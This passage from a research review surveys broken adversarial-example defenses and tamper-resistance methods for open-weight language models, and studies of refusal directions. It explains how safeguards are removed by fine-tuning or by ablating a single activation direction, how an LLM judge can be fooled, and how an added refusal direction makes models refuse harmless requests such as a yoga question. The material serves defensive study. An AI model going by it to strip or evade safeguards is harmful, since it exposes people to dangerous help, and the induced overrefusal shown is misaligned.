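An attacker who knows the network can always use the pictures from the last column, so true robust accuracy can't be higher than that column's figures. At a strength of 20, it is at most 20.6%, not 76.6%. The middle column also barely falls as the strength rises from 8 to 20, which suggests that the attack is getting stuck. The attack was weak even against the undefended ResNet-50, which kept 31.0% accuracy, although ordinarily trained networks usually score close to zero under AutoAttack at this strength.

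Sanyal and colleagues included the attacks from an undefended network because they knew their method might mask gradients. They also noticed that the low-rank network could misclassify a picture and then classify it correctly again as the attack continued. When they stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, they fooled a low-rank ResNet-18 on more than 99% of the pictures they tried. The average change was about 6% of the picture's length as a vector, roughly what a limit of 8 per value allows. The same attack on an ordinary ResNet-18 needed about 2%, so the penalty may have helped a little.

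Most of the gain would therefore probably disappear in an adaptive evaluation, in which testers design attacks for that defense. They would at least stop at the first success, try several starting points and include attacks that don't rely on the network's own gradients.

Another experiment by Sanyal and colleagues also suggests that low rank alone does not make a network harder to fool. They built a low-rank layer into the network, which limits the rank at that point more strictly than a penalty can. This version was about as easy to fool as the ordinary network, and sometimes easier. They attribute this to the layer interfering with training. Ordinary networks also already have low-rank representations. Even without the penalty, about ten directions held most of the variance before the last layer, which is unsurprising for a network that sorts pictures into ten categories.

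### Low-rank weights and low-rank pictures

Some results about "rank" concern weight matrices rather than activations or class regions. In *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019) measured the rank of weight matrices in two small networks. They divided the sum of a matrix's singular values by the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives √*r* for a matrix with *r* equal singular values. Adversarial training lowered this measure for some layers, most clearly the first layer of a network for handwritten digits.

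This could help because removing weights in directions where the data don't vary takes away a means of attack without reducing accuracy. Suppose every input has two coordinates but the second is always zero. A classifier with weights of 1 and 5 works just as well on this data as one with weights of 1 and 0. But an attacker who can move each coordinate by ε can shift the first classifier's score by 6ε and the other classifier's by only ε. Langenberg and colleagues prove a version of this claim for linear classifiers, under a condition on how the weights are spread out.

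They then penalized high-rank and non-sparse weights during ordinary training. This made the networks harder to fool, but they remained less robust than adversarially trained ones. The tests used standard gradient attacks, so part of the improvement could be gradient masking.

*A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar, 2020) treated each color channel of a picture as a matrix and kept only its largest singular values, which lowers its rank and blurs the picture. Adversarially trained networks handled this much better than ordinary ones, with a gap of more than 20 percentage points at some low ranks. Ordinary ImageNet networks relied on components between roughly the 50th and the 100th, which add almost nothing a person can see. This agrees with the account of brittle features, but it shows which parts of a picture the networks rely on, not how many directions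 they use to represent them.

Training on low-rank pictures gave little protection against attacks that tried to make the network choose a particular wrong category. On CIFAR-10, these attacks succeeded 99.93% of the time after training on full pictures and 99.27% after training on pictures of rank 5. On ImageNet, training on pictures of rank 30 reduced their success from 95.87% to 73.19%, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures from 78.35% to 69.07%. Most of the remaining 27% of attacks on this network apparently still led it to some other wrong category, because Jere and colleagues report a "recovery rate" of only 5.15%, which seems to be the share of attacked pictures that still got the right label.

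### Many features merged into one

The best theoretical case for the dimension version comes from work on what gradient descent does when several features predict the same label. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data in well-separated clusters, each labeled +1 or −1, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. They proved that a robust network exists but that ordinary training leads to a fragile one.

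Suppose there are 100 tight clusters in 100 dimensions. The center of cluster *j* lies 10 units from the origin along axis *j*. The first 50 clusters have label +1 and the other 50 have label −1.

One classifier uses a separate neuron for each cluster. Neuron *j* outputs ReLU(*x*ⱼ − 5), so it responds only when coordinate *j* is above 5. The network adds the outputs of the first 50 neurons and subtracts the rest. To turn a +1 into a −1, an attacker at the center of cluster 1 has to lower coordinate 1 and raise one of the last 50 coordinates above 5. The shortest way is to move both by 5, a distance of about 7.1. This is half the distance between two centers, so no classifier can do better for all the clusters.

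The other way is to use two neurons. One adds up the first 50 coordinates and the other adds up the last 50, and the network compares the two sums. At the center of cluster 1, the sums are 10 and 0. If an attacker lowers each of the first 50 coordinates by 0.1 and raises each of the last 50 by 0.1, the sums become 5 and 5. The input is now on the decision boundary, but it has moved a distance of only 1. The small changes add up because the network has merged 50 features into one.

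In general, with *k* clusters whose centers have length √*d*, the network with separate neurons withstands changes of order √*d*, while changes of about √(*d*/*k*) can make the merged network fail. Merging more features therefore makes a network more fragile.

Gradient descent tends toward the merged solution because it needs smaller weights. For networks of this kind, training with very small steps leads toward solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the sum of squared weights while giving every training example an output of at least 1 with the right sign. In the example, the two merged neurons can meet this output requirement with a sum of about 2.8. Giving each cluster its own neuron takes a sum of at least 20, even before adding the thresholds that make the network robust.

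Frei and colleagues show that every solution of this kind is fragile when there are many clusters, however many neurons the network has. So having as many parameters as the law of robustness requires doesn't ensure that training finds a robust solution. Essentially the same small change, with its sign reversed for one of the two labels, fools every such network on almost every input. Adversarial examples for real networks similarly often transfer from one network to another.

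Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyzed training step by step and proved that, when the weights start small, all the neurons for one label come to point along the average of that label's cluster centers. The proof needs strong assumptions, including exactly perpendicular centers and vastly more dimensions than clusters.

They also found a remedy that involves no attacks during training. If each cluster has its own label, the neurons learn separate features, and the classifier withstands changes of order √*d*. To test this on real pictures, they divided the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five. They trained one network to identify only a picture's group and a second to identify all ten categories, then combined the second network's outputs into the same two groups. The second network was more robust under a standard gradient attack.

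This result supports the theory, but finer labels don't solve the problem, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already train on ten labels and are still easy to fool. The theory could explain this if a category such as "dog" itself contains many features that a network merges, but Li and colleagues tested only the step from two labels to ten.

### More parameters and fewer dimensions

A narrow band along a winding curve is nearly one-dimensional, but describing it takes many more numbers than the three needed for a half-plane, which is two-dimensional. Robust networks may need extra parameters for a similar reason, because they have to fit a class region more closely around the pictures that belong in it. If so, *p* can rise while the dimension of the class region falls.

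Low-dimensional class regions imply that a network uses many directions at the input, and they don't imply that it uses few elsewhere. The merged network in the cluster example depends on only two combinations of its 100 input coordinates, so an input can vary in the other 98 directions without changing the output, and the class regions extend freely in at least 98 dimensions. To confine a region to fewer dimensions, a network has to respond to more input directions. The findings on class regions are therefore compatible with the dimension version.

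A robust network can still compress everything into one direction at a later layer, as the smooth lookup table does. The robust network in the cluster example also computes its answer as one weighted sum of 100 neurons.

The claim that robust classifiers use more dimensions therefore doesn't hold as a general rule. But if training attaches one label to many unrelated kinds of input, the network may merge them into a few directions and become fragile. Keeping them separate takes more directions. Safety training may be such a case, since it teaches a model to respond in the same way to requests about weapons, fraud and many other subjects.

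Even then, the theory covers only changes to the input. Someone who can edit the activations can still remove the single direction the last step depends on.

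## Broken defenses, from image classifiers to open-weight language models

The low-rank network that Sanyal and colleagues built looked more than twice as robust as an ordinary one, but pictures that fooled an undefended network often fooled it too. Dozens of other defenses have failed in much the same way, with their designers reporting high accuracy under attack before other researchers found an attack that worked. According to the third premise of the high-dimension hypothesis, such failures happen because the defenses leave brittle cues in place, but the researchers who broke the defenses mostly blamed weak testing.

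### Ten detectors

By 2017, so many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed that some researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and got past all of them. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that the detector exists, one who knows how it works but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it.

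Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial examples with a stronger attack than the detectors' designers had used. Six did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detectors. One detector caught 99% of simple adversarial examples but only 81% of those from the stronger attack, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for each detector, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

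These tailored attacks search for a picture that fools both the classifier and the detector. One defense gave a digit classifier an eleventh category for adversarial examples. It flagged 98.5% of the adversarial examples that Carlini and Wagner had made for the undefended network. When they attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger.

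Some detectors relied on quirks of a dataset. In one set of handwritten digits, adversarial examples have unusual values in the directions along which ordinary digits vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit, where pixels are almost always zero in ordinary images but often aren't in adversarial ones. An attacker can evade such a detector by leaving the border unchanged, and color photographs showed no such difference.

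A tailored attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defense, which can make the defense look more robust than it is. In Carlini and Wagner's first attack on a detector that relied on random changes to the network, the detector still caught 60% of adversarial examples. The attack fell short because the values of its loss function varied too widely for gradient descent to handle.

### How a defense can hide a weakness

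Most attacks on classifiers follow the gradient, so a defense can appear to work by making the gradient useless. We can see how this gradient masking happens in a model with a single input. Suppose the input *x* is the brightness of a gray square, from 0 to 1, and the model answers "light" if *x* is at least 0.5. Its score is *x* − 0.5, and an attacker may change *x* by up to 0.05. At *x* = 0.53 the slope of the score is 1, so the attacker can tell that lowering *x* lowers the score. Lowering *x* to 0.48 makes the model answer "dark".

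Now the defender rounds *x* down to one decimal place and subtracts 0.45 to get the score. The new model gives the same answer as the old one for every input, so 0.48 still fools it. But the score now rises in steps and is flat at 0.53, so an attack that follows the slope doesn't move. The model would look perfectly robust in a test that used only this attack.

The weakness is still easy to find. One in five random guesses within the allowed range falls below 0.5. An attacker can also follow the slope of the undefended model, which leads toward the weakness, and then check the result on the defended model.

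The defender has made the gradient zero at almost every input, but has also made the function as a whole less smooth. At 0.5 the score jumps by 0.1 over no distance, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### Nine defenses from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine papers at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no mathematical proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, while keeping to the limits the designers had set for attackers.

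The seven defenses hid the gradient in three ways. Some used steps like the staircase, and Athalye and colleagues replaced these steps with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. Others randomly changed the picture or the network on every run, which made the gradient from any single run unreliable, so the attack averaged over many runs. The rest sent the picture through a very long computation in which the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control, and an approximation usually worked here too.

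| Defense | What hid the gradient | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Steps | 50% | 0% |
| Compressing or rebuilding the picture | Steps and randomness | Over 60% for the best versions | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the picture first | A long computation | 46% | 9% |

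The paper that proposed the random-resizing defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out by averaging over the random choices.

They also listed signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- Attacks that don't use the network's gradient do better than attacks that do.
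- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the picture.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack succeed more often.

The low-rank network showed the second sign and came close to showing the fifth.

Their rules for evaluation begin with a precise threat model and a claim that others can test, ideally with published code. Designers should then try adaptive attacks, which are built after the defense is final and with full knowledge of it. If the designers change the defense, they need new attacks. They should also count the model as wrong on a picture if any attack fools it there. If two attacks each fool the model on a different half of the pictures, its accuracy is 50% against either attack alone but 0% against an attacker who can try both.

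Adaptive evaluation soon became standard, but it didn't end the failures. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses published at leading conferences, even though the designers of each had tested it with adaptive attacks. Some of the attacks worked on several defenses, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. They concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defense needs its own. If they are right, a network's score under a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is only an upper limit on its robustness.

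### What survived, and what it costs

Of the 32 schemes in these three audits, only two did about as well as their designers had claimed, and both train on adversarial examples. A model trained with Mądry and colleagues' method still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under Athalye and colleagues' attacks. The other scheme, a variant called cascade adversarial training, came with a much weaker claim. It kept about 15% accuracy against changes half as large, while Mądry and colleagues' method keeps more than 70% against changes of that size.

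Adversarial training typically lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by about 8 points. Athalye and colleagues note that training against small changes to every pixel gives only limited robustness against attackers who measure the size of a change differently.

Certified defenses come with a proof that no attack within certain limits can work, so nobody can break them by finding a cleverer one. Randomized smoothing, in the version by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer gets a share *q* of the votes, no change to the picture shorter than

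$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. The proof works because a small shift in the picture leaves the cloud of noisy copies almost where it was, so the vote can't change much. (In practice the defender has to estimate *q* from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability.)

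The drawback of this method is the noise it requires. An attacker who changes every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 out of 255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.74, with values scaled from 0 to 1. To guarantee safety at that distance, σ would have to be about 1.36 with 90% of the votes, and 0.75 even with 99%. On that scale, noise this strong hides nearly everything in the picture. Practical guarantees of this kind therefore cover smaller changes, and the classifier still loses accuracy because it has to recognize noisy pictures.

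### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant language models have a shorter history, and its best-known defense is a descendant of adversarial training. The method of Tamirisa and colleagues, called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), tries to find starting weights from which an attacker's fine-tuning leads nowhere useful. It begins with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. To restrict hazardous knowledge, for example, they first push the model's activations on hazardous texts toward random vectors. The main training then repeats these steps:

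1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how much of the safeguard is left in the copy.
3. Adjust the original weights in the direction that would make the attacked copy safer.
4. In the same update, keep the original model's behavior on harmless text close to what it was.

The simulated attack is the inner loop, and the updates to the original weights, 750 of them in the knowledge experiments, are the outer loop. Working out exactly how each starting weight affects the outcome would mean tracing its influence through all 64 steps. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. If θ′ is the result of attacking θ, the update is

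$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\big(\lambda_1\nabla L_{\text{resist}}(\theta')+\lambda_2\nabla L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)\big)$$

where η is the step size and the other symbols are those of the objective that TAR minimizes. The first gradient comes from the attacked weights, but the update applies it to the original ones.

The choice of *L*<sub>resist</sub> mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's training loss. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps of the attack, but the loss then fell and the attacker recovered. They instead rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the next word of a hazardous text, which blocked the simulated attacker for all 64 steps.

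They tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The scores below are for multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, and lower scores mean a stronger safeguard.

| Subject | No defense | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best earlier method after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
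| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The defense lowered scores on questions about other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that it failed more often against some forms of fine-tuning that use less compute by training only a small number of added weights.

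TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 63.9% against the TAR version. TAR's strong results therefore concern restricting access to knowledge, which is a different task from making a model refuse.

### Running the same attack again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three attacks from the original evaluation on the published biosecurity model. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the attacks failed and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. Those results fell within the range Qi and colleagues saw, but the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the accuracy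 of the undefended model.

An attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack works one time in three, someone who tries it five times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem in RepNoise, a defense that trains a model's activations on harmful requests to look like random noise. Its designers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always used the examples in the same order, so the evaluation had no randomness. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the defended model in the worst of five runs was about as harmful as the undefended model at two of the three training speeds in the original evaluation.

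To see why some attacks on TAR failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss during fine-tuning. The loss shot up in the first few steps because the gradients were enormous, and the resulting changes to the weights probably damaged the model. When they made the early steps more stable, the spike mostly disappeared and the attack succeeded consistently. TAR's resistance may therefore come largely from unstable early training, a kind of instability that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid with their choice of loss. Qi and colleagues don't call this gradient masking, but it seems closely related, because the attacker's usual search fails even though the weakness is still there.

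Further tests suggest that the knowledge also remained. Fine-tuning the TAR model only on text the defense was not supposed to affect restored much of its accuracy on hazardous biology. For RepNoise, a hundred harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behavior. In an early version of the TAR model, changing only the prompt format raised accuracy from 25% to more than 45%. A later version fixed this, but it often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a test of school-level arithmetic problems, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

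Qi and colleagues also objected to averaging over attacks. They said 20 of the 28 attacks in an earlier evaluation of TAR were variations on fine-tuning with one dataset, and only two were of the type that worked best. If 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 60%, the average is 27.5%. That makes the safeguard look successful, even though either of those two attacks defeats it. Athalye and colleagues' rule of counting the best attack on each input avoids this mistake.

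### From thousands of steps to several hundred

The earlier evaluation also claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The attacks that Qi and colleagues repeated ran for 1,000 steps. The current version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps. Casper and colleagues found the same gap across the field, where developers claim resistance to thousands of steps and outside testers confirm it for several hundred.

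Unstable training may explain part of this gap. If an attack wrecks the model in its first ten steps, running it for another 5,000 may not help. The number of steps a model survives is therefore a poor measure of its safeguard's strength, since a different attack could succeed in far fewer steps. This resembles the image defenses whose accuracy barely fell when attackers could make larger changes to the image.

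Hossain and colleagues designed the TamperBench benchmark to catch such errors. For each pairing of an attack with a model, it tries 40 combinations of training settings and keeps the most harmful result that reduces the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. It scores harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly the model complies with dangerous requests. The worst attack scored above 0.74 on all 21 models, five of which had special defenses.

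The published TAR model did best among those five, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended version's. But its accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning had dropped from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses of their choosing to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. TAR lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. These tests measure refusals, where TAR's own results were already modest, so they weaken its claims about knowledge less than Qi and colleagues' tests do.

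Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that attacks simpler than fine-tuning also bypass these defenses, and that none of the defenses they tested fully stopped them.

### Why language models are harder to test

Tests of image classifiers have a clear limit on the attacker and a clear definition of success. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that tests of language models usually have neither. Researchers limit how far an attacker may change an image because turning a picture of a cat into one of a dog isn't an interesting attack on a classifier. A language model should never give dangerous help, whatever the prompt, so a similar limit on prompts makes no sense.

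An attack's success is hard to define because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and even a human reader may not know whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers. These judges make mistakes, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the model. A defense that filters its answers with a similar judge can also get a nearly perfect score without being safe.

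Finding the worst attack is also harder for language models. Words can't change by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so gradients are much less useful for finding bad prompts, and people still find better ones than automated searches do. An evaluator testing for tampering can use gradients with respect to the weights, but has to check that they are informative in a space that often has a thousand times as many dimensions as an image. The evaluator also has to choose many more settings for the attack, and Qi and colleagues' results show how much these can matter.

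Rando and colleagues acknowledge some opposing views, including that preventing jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than image classification, since the model only has to avoid certain behavior rather than answer every input correctly. This is a reasonable point about the task, but it doesn't make checking whether a defense works any easier.

### Raising the attacker's costs

Defenders of tamper resistance can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable. Qi and colleagues accept that current methods may make attacks harder for some attackers, and compare these methods to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it is useful because it specifies both the tools and the time.

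Athalye and colleagues rejected a similar argument for image classifiers, writing that a model is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. But their attackers were limited in how far they could change an image. In tampering, the limit is on effort, so a defense that multiplied the required effort by a thousand would be a real achievement even if every attack eventually worked.

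There is little evidence for such a defense so far. Running an attack five times takes five times the compute, which is no obstacle when a single run takes little. Hossain and colleagues found some protection against a much weaker attack, with few training steps and mostly harmless data. After they tuned a defense called Booster against this attack, the harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, though only to 0.41 on another. Neither Booster nor TAR, tuned in the same way, withstood the full-strength attack. Protection against weaker attacks could still matter for people who weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

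The comparison with safes is also incomplete, because a burglar has to open each safe separately, while someone who removes a model's safeguards can publish the new weights so that nobody else has to repeat the work. Making safeguards harder to remove therefore helps mostly if it deters every capable attacker who is willing to share the result, or at least delays the first one.

### Whether dimension or capacity explains the failures

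The defenses that survived do not tend to have more dimensions or parameters than those that were broken, which suggests that robustness does not depend mainly on having enough of them.

Carlini and Wagner tested a defense that kept only the directions along which images of handwritten digits vary most. When a simple network used 25 of the 784 directions, attacks had to change the image nearly three times as much to succeed. But an undefended convolutional network, the usual type for images, was even more robust, and adding the defense to that type of network did not make it more robust.

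Thermometer encoding with ten levels replaces each pixel value with ten numbers, so 0.53 becomes five ones followed by five zeros. A CIFAR-10 picture then has 30,720 input values instead of 3,072, and the network's first layer needs more weights. The encoding gave no measurable benefit on its own. Combined with adversarial training, it gave 30% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attributed the difference to the weak attack that the encoding's designers had trained against.

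*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak defenses and found them not much harder to beat than their individual parts. An attacker can search for one image that gets past every detector in a combination, and images that got past one detector often got past others. Combining defenses gives real protection only if they don't share a weakness.

Model capacity doesn't seem to explain why some defenses held up and others broke. Randomized smoothing adds no parameters, and adversarial training works on the same network designs that score zero under attack without it. In a few preliminary attacks by Hossain and colleagues, language models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as those with 8 billion.

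*TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) also found no apparent link between size and tamper resistance in eleven models. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher than the 0.6-billion and 4-billion versions, and the TAR model came last because it had lost so much general ability. However, the score multiplies a model's general ability by its error rate on hazardous biology questions, so a model can score well partly because it never learned much biology. Eight of the eleven models had no special defense, so this is weak evidence about how size affects a safeguard.

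The surviving image defenses all deal with the worst case directly, either by training on the strongest attacks available or by proving a limit on what an attack can do. TAR follows the same approach but trains on a small sample of attacks, and re-tests broke it with attacks only slightly different from those its designers had tried. This fits the part of the third premise that says a defense fails if it leaves the weakness in place. It doesn't show that the weakness was a brittle cue in every case, since Nakkiran's "bugs" would produce the same results. None of these audits counted the internal directions that carried a defense, so they can't show whether spreading the defense over more directions would have saved it.

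## How many directions carry a model's refusals

The best-known study of refusal in language models found that a single internal direction carries each model's refusals of harmful requests. Later studies found more directions, but removing one well-chosen direction often still stops most refusals.

### One direction in each of thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions as a candidate refusal direction.

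That difference alone shows only a correlation. Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in many ways, and the candidate direction might not affect whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues therefore tried removing the direction from the activations and adding it. In every model, removing a single direction led the model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse, so the refusals had depended on that direction. Adding the same direction led the model to refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

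Removing the direction had little effect on other abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. Making the change permanent in a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than five dollars in computing.

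However, the direction did not account for every refusal. On a standard set of harmful requests, the altered 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model complied 62.9% of the time without its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 4.4% of the time with it. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Something other than this direction can apparently support refusals in some models, though anyone who has the weights can leave out the system prompt.

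Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They also warn that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that the direction itself might represent a concept such as harm or danger.

### Cones of directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for other directions that pass both tests, and found many. Mixing several perpendicular directions in any positive proportions produces a cone of directions. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, and directions sampled at random from these cones could control refusal. The directions worked less reliably as the cones gained dimensions, but reliability fell more slowly in larger models.

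A direction belongs in the cone only if removing it, on its own, makes the model stop refusing. Larger models use more dimensions to encode refusal, but this gives an attacker more options and doesn't make refusal more robust, because the remaining directions don't act as a backup when one is removed.

Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for separate mechanisms. They found that removing one of two perpendicular directions often weakened the other in later layers, so they used a stricter test that counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other equally strong throughout the network. Several directions passed. Removing one of them usually worked less well than removing the original refusal direction, but in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing four or more together worked better.

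This suggests that several partly separate mechanisms contribute to refusal. But they may be less distinct than they look, because the search optimized all the directions toward the same target answers, which the researchers had generated using the original direction.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared interventions on one, two, three and five directions in two models. For refusals from safety training, one direction worked about as well as several. But when they told the models to refuse every request, even harmless ones, five directions weren't enough to control the behavior reliably. Removing three or more directions also made one model's answers less coherent, which makes that comparison less clear. So refusal isn't always one-dimensional, even if refusals from safety training nearly are.

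### Many directions, one weighted sum

Many directions can control a behavior that has a single point of failure. For example, suppose a model has two internal signals, *a* and *b*, and refuses when *a* + *b* is above 1.5. A harmful prompt sets both to 1, so the sum is 2 and the model refuses. A harmless prompt sets both to 0.

Removing *a* alone, or *b* alone, lowers the sum to 1 and stops the refusal. An attacker can also remove a mixture of the two. If θ is the angle between the removed direction and the *a* axis, the remaining sum is

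$$1-\sin 2\theta$$

which is never more than 1 for angles between 0° and 90°. Adding enough of any of these directions to a harmless prompt's activations also causes a refusal. All of them therefore pass both tests and form a two-dimensional cone, although the model's decision depends on just one sum.

Now suppose the model refuses whenever the sum is above 0.5. Removing *a* or *b* alone still leaves a sum of 1, so the model seems to have a backup. But removing the diagonal direction, at 45°, reduces the sum to 0. Removing one direction is enough for any decision based on a single weighted sum, however many signals feed into it, as in the last step of the smooth lookup table. Real models have many nonlinear steps and may not work this way, but the example shows that counting effective directions doesn't reveal how many an attacker has to remove.

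In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They derived a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

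Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. One made a model stress that it isn't human, while others led to moral judgments or professional disclaimers.

Removing the directions gave a different result. Joad and colleagues removed either a direction derived from one kind of refusal or a single direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds. The table shows how many refusals disappeared on prompts that called for refusal.

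| Model | Direction from one kind of refusal | Direction from all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 0.9% to 73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.1% to 39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 0.0% to 14.1% | 81.1% |

Geometry helps explain why the mixed direction works so well. If 11 directions all have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another, each has a similarity of about 0.74 with their average, so removing the average cuts each direction's squared length by about 55%. If they were all perpendicular, the reduction would be only 9%.

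The low figures for single directions are harder to interpret because Joad and colleagues also report that removing a general safety direction made most safety-related refusals collapse. But the mixed direction is the one that matters to an attacker, who can choose whichever direction works best.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a component shared by even less similar kinds of refusal. They compared refusals on safety grounds with refusals to answer questions about things that don't exist or that the model can't know. In six models, the directions for these two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 in the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues propose that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing, and later layers supply the reason.

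### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model has to recognize a harmful request before it can refuse it, and these two steps seem to use different directions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined activations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the formatting that follows the instruction, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. When the model accepted a harmful request, the activations fell in the harmful cluster at the first point and the accepted cluster at the second.

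Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues included a question with each harmless instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

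This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than trigger refusals, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgment. In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers explained that they count "No" as a refusal word in this test, so the refusal direction might produce "No" regardless of the model's judgment.

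Other results support the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal while the activations still represented the request as harmful, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its harmfulness signal. The harmfulness direction also varied more across types of risk than the refusal direction did. This suggests that a fairly complex process for recognizing harm feeds into a much simpler signal to refuse.

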